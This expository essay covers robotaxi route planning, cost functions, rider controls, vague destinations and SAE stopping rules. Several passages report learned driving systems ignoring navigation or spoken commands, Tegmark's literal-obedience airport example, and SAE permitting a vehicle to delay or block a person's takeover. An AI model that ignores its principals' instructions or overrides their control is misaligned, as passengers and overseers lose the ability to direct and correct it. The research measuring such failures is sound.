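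A* uses rough estimates because perfect ones would require having already solved the problem. It still finds the best route as long as no estimate is too high and the estimate never falls by more than a road's cost from one end of that road to the other. The obvious estimate is the straight-line distance to the destination divided by the highest speed anywhere on the map. This meets both conditions, but it is so far below the actual travel time that, according to Bast and colleagues, it speeds up the search for the quickest route little or not at all.

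A better estimate uses landmarks. The software picks a few junctions near the edge of the map and stores the driving time between them and everywhere else. If one landmark is 30 minutes from the car and 12 minutes from the destination, the destination must be at least 18 minutes from the car, since otherwise the car could reach the landmark in under 30 minutes by driving through the destination.

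Route-planning software that uses contraction hierarchies does most of its computation before anyone requests a route. The software ranks the junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. When a removal would cut the quickest path between two neighbouring junctions, the software adds a shortcut with the same total travel time. For example, if the quickest path from A to B goes through C and takes 3 minutes, removing C adds a 3-minute shortcut from A to B. When someone requests a route, one search runs forward from the start and another runs backward from the destination, and both move only towards more important junctions. The software then replaces the shortcuts on the best path with the roads they represent.

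People drive long distances in much the same way, from a side street to a main road to a motorway and back down at the other end, but the software calculates which junctions matter instead of relying on the official class of the road. Calculating this for the European map took about five minutes. After that, the average search examined 280 junctions and took 110 microseconds, roughly 20,000 times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm.

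Changes in traffic make some of this preparation out of date. Once the road from C to B takes 6 minutes, the 3-minute shortcut is wrong. One remedy, Customizable Route Planning, divides the map into cells once, because the road layout rarely changes, and recalculates only the time needed to cross each cell when traffic changes. A search then takes about 1.7 milliseconds, which is about fifteen times as long as with contraction hierarchies but still too short for a passenger to notice.

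All of these methods are exact, so they find equally good routes when given the same costs. Switching algorithms changes the amount of computation, but it can change the passenger's route only when routes tie. If a route seems strange to the passenger, the cause is the map, the traffic data or the cost function.

### Travel times that nobody knows yet

A route planner relies on traffic predictions, because conditions farther along the route may change before the car gets there. Some changes, such as rush hour, are regular, and the planner can account for them by giving each road a travel time that depends on when the car enters it. Dijkstra's algorithm still finds the fastest route, provided that a car can never leave a road sooner by entering it later.

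Accidents and sudden closures do not follow a regular pattern, so the planner recalculates the route during the trip when they occur. Waymo says its cars may change course if they miss a turn, cannot join a turning lane because of traffic, or come to something hard to get past.

Before the trip, the planner has to represent each road's uncertain travel time with a single number, usually the average. Suppose a motorway takes 22 minutes on four days out of five and 50 minutes on the fifth, while the side streets always take 30. The motorway's average is 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 50 = 27.6 minutes, so a planner that minimises the average takes the motorway. But a passenger whose train leaves in 35 minutes would do better on the side streets, because on the motorway she would miss it one day in five.

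Average travel times also suit the software, because they can be added from one road to the next, and Dijkstra's algorithm minimises such a sum. The chance of arriving by a deadline cannot be added up this way, since time saved on one road may or may not cover a delay on another. Bast and colleagues note a related problem when costs vary by time of day. If the total cost differs even slightly from travel time plus fixed charges, finding the best route becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every network. In practice, approximate methods make negligible errors.

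### How goals pass down through the planning layers

The route planner sets the goals for the layers below it, but its own goal must come from outside the software. In a 2007 race, for example, the organisers supplied the goal in a computer file.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. Twenty-four hours before the race, each team received a road network file, much like the map in a satellite navigation device, with the positions of roads, lanes, junctions and parking spaces. On race day, the teams received a mission file listing the checkpoints their vehicle had to cross. Each vehicle had three missions, and the teams had six hours to cover 60 miles.

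The documentation of ROS, an open-source software project for robots, still includes code for reading these files. The mission has fields for speed limits and a list of checkpoint numbers, but none for the roads between checkpoints, so the vehicle had to find its own route to the places DARPA chose.

A team whose corresponding author was Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon University divided the work into five components. In its summary, Struble, Taylor and colleagues describe a mission planner that finds an efficient route through the road network, a behavioural layer that carries out the route and adapts to traffic, and a motion planner that selects the best feasible path. None of these layers could remove a checkpoint from the list. To reach one on the far side of the course, the mission planner might choose a left turn at the second junction, the behavioural layer might decide to move into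 the left lane and wait for a gap, and the motion planner might select a curve a few metres long.

DARPA also set part of the cost function by converting penalties for errors and dangerous behaviour into extra time. A team that wanted to win therefore had to count the possible penalty for a risky manoeuvre as added travel time.

Information also moves up to the route planner. When traffic keeps a Waymo car from getting into the turning lane, the planner has to find another route to the same address.

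### Does a learned driving system still receive its route from outside?

Many researchers now replace most of these layers with an end-to-end system, a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings directly into a path for the next few seconds. The network typically learns by imitating recordings of human drivers. Since nobody writes separate rules for lanes and gaps, one question is whether anybody still has to supply the route.

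Recent self-driving systems receive route instructions as input. *Mimir* (2025) defines the task as producing a series of positions and headings from past sensor readings, the vehicle's speed and acceleration, and a command, which is "turn left", "turn right", "go straight" or "unknown". *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) takes more detailed instructions, namely a prompt describing the overall goal, a target point and a high-level command. *AutoE2E* (2026), an open-source model from the Autoware Foundation, combines camera images with a detailed map and route information.

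The older algorithms often plan a route that is then given to the neural network. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes navigation information as a route planned in advance by A*, together with turn-by-turn directions. The paper's model receives the centre line of the route for the next 40 metres and directions such as "keep left" with a distance and a time. The paper notes that ordinary navigation services already provide both.

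Cameras cannot replace this input, because at a crossroads they show every exit but not which one leads to the friend's house. *Mimir* describes systems that first predict a "goal point" and then plan a path towards it. That point lies within the short stretch the network is planning, so choosing it is more like picking a lane than a destination. A larger network might one day learn to plan whole routes from a map, but it would still need the address as an input.

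The network may not follow the route it receives. Hua and colleagues tested Transfuser, an established learned driving system, on NAVSIM, a test built from real driving data. Giving it random or wrong commands hardly changed its score, and removing the commands slightly improved it.

A network may ignore commands because of how it was trained. *Latent-Centroid Steering* (2026) describes a network that learns by reducing the average difference between its path and the human driver's. If most drivers in the recordings went straight, the network can keep this difference small by going straight regardless of the command. The paper's term for this is "conditional policy collapse", and its example is a network that keeps to its lane when the command is to turn left.

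The usual tests do not detect whether a network ignores its navigation commands. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that NAVSIM pairs each scene with only the command that the human driver carried out, so a network can get full marks by guessing the driver's path from the scene without using the command. They therefore took 14,918 scenes at junctions and added commands for every other direction that the road layout allowed. Hydra-MDP, one of the best systems of its type, ignored more than 30 per cent of the added commands.

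Wu and colleagues measure how well a system follows commands by multiplying two numbers for each command. The first is 1 if the path ends on the commanded route and 0 if it does not, and the second is a general driving score that covers safety, comfort and progress. A scene's result is the average over all possible commands. At a crossroads with three possible commands, a network that always goes straight on with a driving score of 0.9 would get (0 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.3. The system that Wu and colleagues built and trained on the added commands scored 77.5 out of 100, and the same training also made systems of other designs follow commands better.

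Hua and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the commands. In a roundabout, a car that is going forward is sometimes labelled "turn left". A driver who changes lanes early for a distant turn gets the label "go forward", which gives the network no reason for the lane change. When Hua and colleagues gave Transfuser the centre line and fuller directions, its NAVSIM score rose from 84.0 to 85.5. The gain suggests that better directions help a network to drive, but it is weak evidence that the network now follows them, because Wu and colleagues criticised this score for hardly measuring obedience.

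These results come from research models over stretches of a few seconds, and none of the papers tests a commercial robotaxi. *AutoE2E* had not yet driven in a validated test where its own decisions affected what happened next. When the network ignores a command, it is repeating what drivers usually did in similar scenes, which is no more a sign of self-government than the Cruise car's malfunction was. A route planner above the network would respond by finding a new path to the address the passenger gave.

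### The value judgements inside a cost

Travel times are easy to add up, but passengers also care about tolls, comfort and safety. To compare routes on all of these, a developer has to convert them into a common unit, which requires judging how much each matters relative to the others.

Suppose a toll road costs $4 and saves ten minutes. If the developer values a minute at 20 cents, the planner counts the toll as 20 extra minutes and avoids the road. At 80 cents a minute, the toll counts as only 5 extra minutes, so the planner chooses the road. Traffic data can't determine which value is right, because that depends on who is travelling, why, and how much money they have.

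Comfort also has to be converted into time. A road full of speed bumps may be two minutes faster than a smooth one, so someone has to decide how many extra minutes it is worth driving to avoid a bump. A developer who leaves bumps out of the calculation sets that number to zero.

Risk is harder to weigh, partly because the passenger does not bear all of it. A left turn across fast traffic might save a minute but slightly raise the chance of a crash with a cyclist, who has no say in the route. Waymo says that its cars sometimes change route to avoid a busy intersection, and that the best route for its cars may differ from the best one for a human driver. A passenger in a hurry might have preferred the intersection. A cost function can also favour someone other than the passenger, such as the operator, so a planner that works correctly may still choose a worse route for the passenger.

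A planner can put off the conversion by keeping every route unless another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The routes it keeps are called a Pareto set. In the jammed network, A-B-D takes 9 minutes, 5 of them on the motorway, and A-C-D takes 10 minutes, none of them on the motorway. The planner keeps both because each is better on one count. It discards A-C-B-D, which takes 13 minutes and spends as long on the motorway as A-B-D. Somebody must still choose between the remaining two, and on a large map the set can contain too many routes to show a person.

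Bast and colleagues describe a simpler option, in which the planner minimises αc₁ + (1 − α)c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are two kinds of cost and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight can be chosen when someone requests a route, and software can work out the values of α at which the best route changes. Passengers could therefore technically set some of these rates themselves, for example with a slider from "quicker" to "more scenic" on which each position gives a different route. Choosing "as fast as possible" would set every cost except travel time to zero, which few people who ask for it want.

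Some considerations are hard limits that the planner cannot trade against travel time. If the law closes a road to a vehicle, the planner removes that edge from the graph, however much time the road would save. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three of them drove into a construction zone on 5 November. In another incident, on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

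After the ban in California, Waymo chose to stop freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that its cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, and that this had happened before. A passenger could still choose San Francisco airport as her destination, but the car would take surface streets. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, says of that route that "it's not a lot of fun".

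### What riders can choose about the route

Waymo's app shows a rider the route before she books, with one line for the car's way to her and another for the trip to her destination. Waymo compares this to typing an address into a navigation app, but a driver using a navigation app has more control over the route. In Google Maps, she can say "avoid tolls", "avoid highways" or "show alternate routes", according to Google's list of voice commands. Waymo's *Freeway routes* recommends previewing the route before each ride and describes no way to pick a different one, though a rider who dislikes the route can decline the ride.

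Riders had some say in whether their trips used freeways while freeways were available. When Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, riders could join a list of people who wanted them, LAist reported. Joining did not guarantee that a given trip would use the freeway. Waymo used it when it was "meaningfully faster", and the company decided how many minutes counted as meaningful. It also diverted trips for its own reasons. Waymo warned in one of its *Announcements* that more cars might take Interstate 280 because of roadworks on Highway 101, and that trips to San José's airport would use some surface streets for the time being.

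The closest a rider can come to choosing the route is to add stops, up to four. The woman who wanted to see the lights on Elm Street could make Elm Street a stop. The planner would then find one route from her position to Elm Street and another from there to her friend's house, and join them. This method is clumsy because Waymo introduced a fee for extra stops, and the car would have to pull over at a place she only wanted to drive past. She still could not choose the roads before or after the stop.

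Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route and doesn't change it when it chooses a detour, though the detour takes the rider longer. Riders therefore have no reason to suspect, as taxi passengers long have, that the car is taking a longer route to increase the fare. The fare rule does not compensate passengers who arrive late.

Riders have far more control over the cabin than over the route. They can set the temperature, music and seats, and on arrival they can tell the car to pull ahead to a better spot. In Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, they can also talk to Google's Gemini, an AI assistant. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) explains that Gemini can pass on a request to pull over but has no other control over the car's movement or routing, so riders can't use it to take another road.

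The limits can surprise people who are used to navigation apps. InsideEVs' *‘Usually My Commute Is 20-30 Minutes’* describes a San Francisco woman whose first Waymo ride took an hour because the car avoided freeways. She wondered whether she had missed an option to change the route. She could have added a stop, or joined the list for freeway trips and hoped that the planner would choose one. Joining the list could not have helped after the suspension in November 2026.

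## Vague, inferred and spoken destinations

So far, the woman in San Francisco has entered an exact address, which gives the route planner a single destination. People are often less exact with taxi drivers. They ask for "a pharmacy" or "somewhere quiet", or they say "the usual place" and expect the driver to remember it.

One way to compare such instructions is by the set of places that would satisfy the passenger's request. A street address allows one place, and "a pharmacy" allows as many as there are pharmacies. The vehicle's discretion over the destination is the choice it has left within that set. "Go by Elm Street" narrows a set of routes in the same way.

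### A town with 4,096 addresses

A hypothetical town has 4,096 addresses, 16 of which are pharmacies. One bit is the amount of choice that a yes-or-no answer settles when it halves the options. A passenger who names an exact address supplies 12 bits, because halving 4,096 options 12 times leaves one. An instruction with n acceptable end points leaves log₂ n bits to the vehicle, so a request for any pharmacy in town leaves it 4 bits.

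| Instruction | Acceptable end points | Bits the passenger supplies | Bits left to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street address | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| "A pharmacy" | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| "Anywhere" | 4,096 | 0 | 12 |

Bits are a convenient way to measure how much of a choice a passenger and software each make. If an app narrows the 16 pharmacies to four, it settles 2 bits, and the passenger settles the other 2 when she taps one of them.

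But the number of bits left to the car does not measure how much its choice matters. In a town with two hospitals, a passenger who says "a hospital" leaves the car only 1 bit, but if the passenger is having a stroke and only one hospital has a stroke unit, the car's choice may determine whether they recover. A father who says "anywhere" because his baby sleeps only in a moving car leaves it 12 bits, but he doesn't care where it goes.

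The count also depends on the map. If the map listed a front door and a back door for every building, every instruction, even a street address, would leave one more bit undecided. The calculation treats all end points as equally useful, but if a passenger needs medicine late on a Sunday and only one pharmacy in town is open, "a pharmacy" leaves the vehicle nothing to choose.

### Nearest, usual, quiet and surprising

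A passenger who asks for "the nearest pharmacy" leaves the car almost no discretion, even if she doesn't know where that is. Her request is a rule that picks out one place, and the car only has to calculate which. The car still has a little discretion because "nearest" could mean the fewest minutes or the fewest miles.

"The usual place" also has one acceptable end point, but no map shows which place it is. The car has to infer it from the passenger's past trips, and could get it wrong even with complete information about the town.

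"Somewhere quiet" has no definite set of destinations. A library qualifies and a building site does not, but a park beside a main road might. To pick a destination, the car needs a standard for how quiet the place must be, and a stricter standard leaves fewer places. A passenger who wants to make a phone call would probably set a lower standard than one who wants to sleep.

A passenger who says "surprise me" deliberately leaves the choice of destination to the car. Some destinations, such as a rubbish tip, would still be unwelcome, even though she did not rule them out. The car could check by asking "Would you like the beach?", but that would spoil the surprise.

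Even fairly ordinary requests can be hard for software to interpret. *LLMAP* (2025) describes a route planner built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that lets users correct its mistakes in conversation. In one example, a user asked it to "quickly" find something, and the planner mistakenly treated this as a request for a fast route. Another user mentioned a deadline without giving the time, so the planner could not determine the time limit.

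### Predicted destinations, and whether silence is consent

Some cars propose a destination before the driver asks for one. *Maps and Navigation*, part of Tesla's Model S manual, describes an optional feature called Automatic Navigation. If the driver has synced her phone's calendar and an event with a valid address starts within two hours, the car suggests going there. On weekdays it can also set a route from home to work between 5 and 11 a.m., and from work to home between 3 and 11 p.m. Any destination the driver enters overrides the prediction.

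A driver with no destination in mind can touch "Hungry" for a list of popular restaurants or "Lucky" for attractions such as museums. This is close to "surprise me", but the driver still has to pick a place and press a button to go there.

In a 2017 description quoted in Brown's *Elon Musk*, Tesla said a passenger could get into one of its planned self-driving cars and say nothing. The car would take her to the place in her calendar or, if the calendar was empty, home. Musk added that the car "won't even need to ask you most of the time".

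Silence can count as consent under some conditions. A driver who switches on Automatic Navigation has given a standing instruction, roughly "on weekday mornings, take me to work unless I object". She knows what her silence will mean, and she can object by entering another address.

The same silence means much less from a friend who has borrowed the car and never agreed to the arrangement, or from a passenger who has fallen asleep. A calendar entry is not an instruction either, because it may be for a meeting she intends to skip or one a colleague added.

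A wrong prediction is also more serious in a driverless car, because the car would take its passenger toward the wrong place, whereas a person at the wheel can ignore the screen and drive somewhere else. A navigation device in TomTom's *About Destination Prediction* asks "Going to work?" even when the prediction is certain. There is more reason to ask in a driverless car, and the passenger can answer in one word.

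A driver's silence about the route is less worrying, because every route on offer leads to the place she named. A Tesla can offer up to three alternative routes, and if the driver does not choose one in time, it selects the fastest, even though she might have preferred one with a better view.

### To the airport, as fast as possible

A passenger can name an exact destination and still get a trip they didn't want. Scientific American quotes an example from Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI. If someone tells a "super-AI car" to reach the airport as fast as possible, it will, "but you'll arrive chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". Tegmark gave the example in an interview, during a discussion of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, to show how precise obedience can backfire.

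Futurism's *What is AI?* has a longer version, in which an "obedient intelligent car" does "not what you wanted but literally what you asked for". It illustrates the general danger that an AI system built for a beneficial purpose may find a destructive way to achieve it.

The failure comes from the cost function, which gives no weight to the passenger's nausea, other road users or the police. The destination plays no part in it, since the airport is a single end point and the car reaches it.

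A car obeys an instruction literally if the result fits the wording, and it serves the passenger's intention if the result is what the passenger was trying to get. Usually one trip does both. But if a passenger asks for the nearest pharmacy and it is closed, a literal car would stop outside it, while a car that served the intention would go to the next pharmacy.

Acting on a passenger's inferred intention is also risky, because the car may infer it wrongly. For example, a passenger who asks to go to a closed pharmacy may be meeting a friend outside it. Following instructions literally is more predictable, and anyone can check what the car did against what the passenger said. The car can reduce the risk by proposing a change before departing from an instruction, as a taxi driver would by saying "I think that one's shut".

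### Testing whether words change what a car does

Wu and colleagues found that learned driving systems often ignore a route planner's commands. They may also ignore spoken instructions, and a single success doesn't rule this out. If a passenger says "turn left" and the car turns left, it might have turned left anyway.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran each scene twice with conflicting instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight on". Both runs started with the same map, other vehicles and random simulator settings. The systems had to rely on the words because they did not receive the destination or turn commands in any other form. To confirm that both instructions could be carried out, the researchers completed every task using software that had access to the answers.

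The main test used 64 pairs of instructions in the CARLA driving simulator, each in three wordings, for a total of 384 runs per system. The score for single instructions is the share of runs that succeed, and the score for pairs is the share of pairs in which the system carries out both instructions. At a junction, a system that always turned left would score 50 per cent on single instructions and zero on pairs.

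The six main systems did badly both on single instructions and on pairs of opposite instructions. Their percentages amount to 118 successes in 2,304 runs, and for 93.2 per cent of those successes the same system failed the opposite instruction. LMDrive had the best score on single instructions, 12.24 per cent, but never completed a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each completed two of the 192 pairs (1.04 per cent), and no system completed a pair in all three wordings.

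Some tasks involved going to specific destinations, such as parking space B208 and then F206. There were no successes in 504 runs of tasks that required visiting places in order, using a fallback or returning to a remembered place.

A system can drive well and still get these results. In a separate test on scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road, and scored 97.17 out of 100 for progress along a reference path, but it did not complete a single pair.

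Strict marking accounts for part of the failure. A car told to park in B204 had to stop inside the space at a valid angle and stay there. Under looser criteria, SimLingo satisfied both instructions in 35.94 per cent of pairs, so some of its failures under the strict criteria may have been incomplete attempts. The test also provides little evidence about robotaxis, which get their routes from a route planner, not from a passenger's sentence.

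*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) describes another experiment, which used recordings of real streets. The researchers added passengers' instructions to OpenEMMA, an open-source system that predicts a car's path from its front camera. Annotators had written the instructions by imagining what they would say to a taxi driver to make the car move as it did in the recording. The researchers then measured how far the predicted path was from the real one in 849 scenes, with and without instructions.

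Instructions cut the average error by 98.7 per cent, but most of that reduction came from about twenty scenes in which OpenEMMA made wild predictions without instructions. With those scenes removed, the best wording for each scene cut the error by 5.1 per cent, and the average wording increased it slightly.

Even the 5.1 per cent is probably an overestimate. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues chose the best wording by comparing each result with the correct path. OpenEMMA's output varies somewhat from run to run, so picking the best of several attempts would reduce the error even if the wording made no difference.

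Instructions of four words or fewer did worst, raising the average error from 3.00 to 3.32, while those of nine to twelve words reduced it slightly. This is a drawback in a system meant for passengers, who are likely to say "turn left here" more often than a twelve-word sentence.

### Inferring a destination that nobody stated

*Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers where a passenger wants to go from what she says and from information about her situation. The researchers collected 1,120 descriptions of car journeys from 226 adults through questionnaires and interviews. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to produce an altered version of each description as extra training data. They tested the system on 240 of the real descriptions, which they had kept out of training.

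The system infers the passenger's purpose, destination, urgency, condition, preferences and risk tolerance. It uses these to produce an objective for the trip and one of three driving styles: aggressive, standard or conservative. It got the trip objective right in 81.25 per cent of test cases, compared with 37.5 per cent for the same language model before training. At that rate, a car that acted on these inferences without asking would have the wrong objective on nearly one trip in five.

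Given only the passenger's words, the system averaged 51.25 per cent across trip objective and driving style. Adding her personal details, feelings, behaviour and any emergency raised this to 58.96 per cent. Also adding a description of the scenario raised it to 83.34 per cent.

That last jump is less impressive than it looks, because a scenario may contain the answer. In one published example, a mother says only that she wants a smooth ride because she is holding her one-month-old baby. Nobody could infer from her words that the correct destination is a hospital, but the written scenario, which a real car would not have, includes the phrase "urgently needs to reach the hospital".

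Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they used written records instead of video or sound from inside a car, and that they have not tested the system with passengers in real vehicles.

A vehicle can guard against a wrong inference by asking the passenger. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system for autonomous taxis that restates each request and asks whether it understood correctly before acting. But the system converts every request into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", so it would respond to a request for a pharmacy with a question about driving style.

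A car that asked too many questions would be tiresome to use, so *From Intent to Action* (2026) tests whether language models can tell when to ask. It contains 202 scenarios involving voice commands in cars and seven possible responses, including carrying out the command, asking what the person meant and asking for confirmation.

### What riders can say to a robotaxi

Voice assistants in commercial robotaxis have much less control than these research systems. In Waymo's Ojai vehicles, where Gemini became available to all riders in August 2026, the assistant can pass on a request to pull over but cannot change the route, according to Alvarez's *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* (2026). Waymo says Gemini has no access to real-time driving data.

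Gemini can still influence where people go. A rider may ask it for the best coffee shop nearby, and Gemini has to interpret "best" and name a place. If she likes the suggestion, she must enter it in Waymo's app herself. She makes the final choice, but probably from the one or two places Gemini mentioned.

An early version of the instructions for Waymo's Gemini assistant shows how the company planned to handle unclear requests. Jane Manchun Wong found the text, which is more than 1,200 lines long, in the code of Waymo's app before the assistant launched and published it in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant*. The functions listed for Gemini covered the lights, music, temperature, fan and calls to rider support, but not the route.

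When a request was unclear, Gemini was to guess the meaning and ask for confirmation. If a rider said "What's the way?", it would ask whether she wanted to see the route. If a rider complained vaguely about comfort, it was to ask a question when several actions might help and act at once when one was clearly the most likely. If the matter was outside its control, it was to direct the rider to the screen.

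If a rider said "Let me out here" while the car was moving, Gemini's early instructions were to explain that it could not stop the car or change the route, and to direct the rider to the app or, for an urgent stop, the pull-over button. In July 2026, Waymo announced that riders could request a pull-over by voice, so other parts of the early instructions may also be out of date.

Waymo's restriction is a design decision. *DiMA* (2025) describes an assistant for the app of the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, which must handle choosing a destination, booking the car and changing the destination during a ride. However, DiDi's assistant matches passengers with human drivers, who can ask about a strange new address before driving there.

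### The "agentic vehicles" proposal

A car that can work out what "somewhere quiet" means has an ability that the SAE levels do not describe. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proposes the term "agency" for it. The paper defines autonomy as the capacity to carry out tasks under internal rules without external control, and agency as the capacity to interpret or form goals, weigh alternatives, deal with people and other machines, and adapt. It summarises autonomy as "what to do and how to do it" and agency as "why to do it and what else can be done".

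The summary fits robotaxis imperfectly, because the passenger supplies much of "what to do" when she enters an address. The distinction is still useful, since a car may drive very well but be able to process only destinations given as addresses.

Yu and colleagues offer five levels of agency as an illustration.

| Level | What the vehicle can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, non-agentic | Follows fixed rules without understanding context or intent | Basic cruise control |
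| 1, context-aware responder | Adapts to traffic and weather and accepts preset inputs | Rerouting around a jam |
| 2, dialogic | Understands high-level goals in simple language | "Take me to a quiet place" |
| 3, adaptive | Clarifies unclear goals in conversation and explains its plans | Offers alternatives when a road closes |
| 4, ethical, social and reflective | Handles ethical dilemmas and forms its own goals "with guardrails" | Detects a fault and arranges its own repair |

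Yu and colleagues then combine agency and autonomy in a matrix with one on each axis, which gives nine main combinations. A robotaxi that accepts only an address has high autonomy and low agency. A car with a human driver and an assistant that can discuss where to have lunch has low autonomy and fairly high agency. They do not regard the high end of either axis as better, because both bring risks. They suggest that a combination in the middle may suit some uses best.

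The matrix is more convincing than the levels. The levels put understanding "a quiet place" and forming goals on a single scale, as if a car that got better at the first would eventually start doing the second. They also include conversation and ethical reasoning, so a silent vehicle that picked all its own destinations would be hard to classify.

Interpreting a goal and choosing one are different abilities, because a machine can have either without the other. A car that correctly identifies "the usual place" has interpreted an instruction but hasn't chosen the destination. A much simpler machine could pick one of the town's 4,096 addresses at random and drive there, supplying all 12 bits needed to specify the destination without understanding any language.

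In the Level 4 example, a car that books its own repair takes on a task nobody mentioned, but the repair presumably serves the owner, who wants a working car. The example therefore doesn't show a car with goals of its own in a strong sense either.

### When interpretation becomes choice

Many instructions require the car both to interpret what the passenger meant and to choose a place. A reasonable test for telling the two apart is whether the car could be mistaken about what she meant. It is interpreting when it rules out places that don't fit her intention, and choosing when it picks one of several remaining places that she would accept equally.

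One test is to imagine asking the passenger "Which one did you mean?" before the car sets off. If she had said "the usual place", she would name somewhere, so the car is interpreting her request, even if its guess is uncertain. If she had said "a pharmacy", she might reply that any will do, which leaves the car 4 bits of choice. With "somewhere quiet", the car is interpreting when it rules out the building site and choosing when it picks the library over an equally quiet garden.

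In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, a nauseous passenger wishes aloud that the car would slow down or stop, and the system infers "safe roadside location" as her destination. The system interprets her remark as a request to stop, but which stretch of roadside to use is mostly its own choice, since she is unlikely to have one in mind.

One objection is that nobody can observe an intention, so a company could describe almost any choice as interpretation. Suppose a pharmacy chain pays a robotaxi operator to bring it everyone who asks for "a pharmacy". The operator might claim that this is what passengers usually mean. But if they would have accepted any pharmacy, their intentions cannot explain why the car went to that chain. The operator made that choice, so the car was no more autonomous from the operator just because the passenger had left the destination open.

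The criterion is harder to apply when the passenger has no settled intention. A passenger who asks for a pharmacy may not have thought about which one until the car asks her, and then decide that she would like the one with parking. Asking lets her make that part of the choice herself. If the car drives to a pharmacy without parking instead of asking, it makes that part of the choice for her, although it has not misread her, because she had not yet formed a preference.

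## When the vehicle does not do what the passenger asks

Even when a passenger gives a robotaxi a clear address, it may not take her there. It may reject the address, stop on the way, or take her somewhere she didn't choose. The cause may be a limit someone set before she booked, an emergency during the ride, or instructions from another person the car also obeys, and the passenger may not be able to tell which.

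### Limits set in advance

A passenger in Nashville could not take a Waymo to the zoo until the company enlarged its service area in October 2026. The company, not the car, was responsible for both the earlier refusals and the change of policy.

According to SAE International, Level 3 and Level 4 driving features monitor the limits of their operational design domain while running and prevent anyone from using them outside it. Some limits take more judgement to enforce than others. For a boundary on a map, the software only has to compare the address with the boundary. But weather and lane markings can change within minutes, and SAE International leaves it to the system to determine when a change is bad enough to end normal driving. In one of its examples, a Level 3 motorway feature needs visible lane lines but gets past a short stretch of worn ones by other means, such as following the vehicle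 ahead. If the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

Even a Level 5 car may reject a destination. SAE International gives the example of a car that can drive on any road in the United States but, for legal or business reasons, cannot cross into Canada or Mexico. It is still Level 5 because the limit does not come from its driving system's capabilities.

Traffic law sets another limit. A passenger who is late for a train might want the car to break the speed limit and be willing to accept the risk. Her consent isn't enough, because the speed limit also protects people outside the car. Traffic laws restrict what any principal can ask of the car, just as they restrict what a passenger can ask of a human taxi driver. The legislature is not itself a principal, because the car does not make the trip on its behalf.

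### Stopping before the destination

When a trip has to end early, a Level 4 or Level 5 system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The purpose of this stop, as SAE International defines it, is to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". At Level 4, J3016 lists three events that lead to it:

- a failure that affects the driving
- the approaching limit of the operational design domain
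- a request from a user

The first two end the trip whether or not the passenger agrees, while the third ends it because she asked. In all three cases, an observer would see the car pull over with its hazard lights on and could not tell whether the passenger had asked it to stop.

The car may stop in its lane or leave the traffic first. In one example, a driverless car confined to a city centre responds to a failure by turning on its hazard lights, parking on the shoulder and calling for help. On the way to a stopping place, a system may drive more slowly than usual and temporarily leave its operational design domain. SAE International also allows the car to return by itself to a dispatching facility and makes no exception for a car with a passenger, who could in principle be taken there instead of to the chosen destination.

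If a failure disables the driving system, for instance by cutting both its main and backup power, a separate function may stop the vehicle wherever it is. SAE International does not count this as reaching a minimal risk condition, because the driving system is no longer operating. For the same reason, it would be odd to call the stop a refusal.

The definition of "minimal risk" mentions only the risk of a crash, so a stop that meets it may still leave the passenger in danger. A stop on a quiet shoulder, for example, may be the safest outcome for traffic but a bad one for a passenger who is bleeding or who ordered the ride to get away from someone.

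### What a passenger can demand

SAE International notes that passengers in driverless vehicles without controls for a human driver may be able to demand a stop, for example by pulling an emergency lever. The system then decides where to stop. It brings the car to a minimal risk condition if it can, perhaps because there is a shoulder beside it, and otherwise stops in its path. SAE's standard, J3016, imposes no requirements, so it does not oblige manufacturers to fit such a lever. Waymo's pull-over button serves much the same purpose.

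Other vehicles let a person take over the driving, and how quickly they must hand over control depends on the level of automation. At Levels 1 to 3, the system disengages as soon as the person in the driver's seat asks. At Level 3, this is because that person may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor, such as broken suspension. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay disengaging.

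SAE International gives two examples of a delayed handover. A car in a tight bend may hand over control gradually, as the driver shows through the steering wheel that she is fully engaged. A car travelling at high speed in a tightly packed convoy may first leave the convoy, because a human driver might not be able to keep such small gaps safely. Engineers may also design a Level 4 or Level 5 system that does not let the person take over when something goes wrong, if they think her intervention would make a crash more likely.

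A delay of this kind is a refusal that lasts a few seconds. The car will do what the passenger asked, but the system controls when. She has good reason to want that in a bend, but on a straight, empty road it gives her no way to check whether there is a good reason for the delay.

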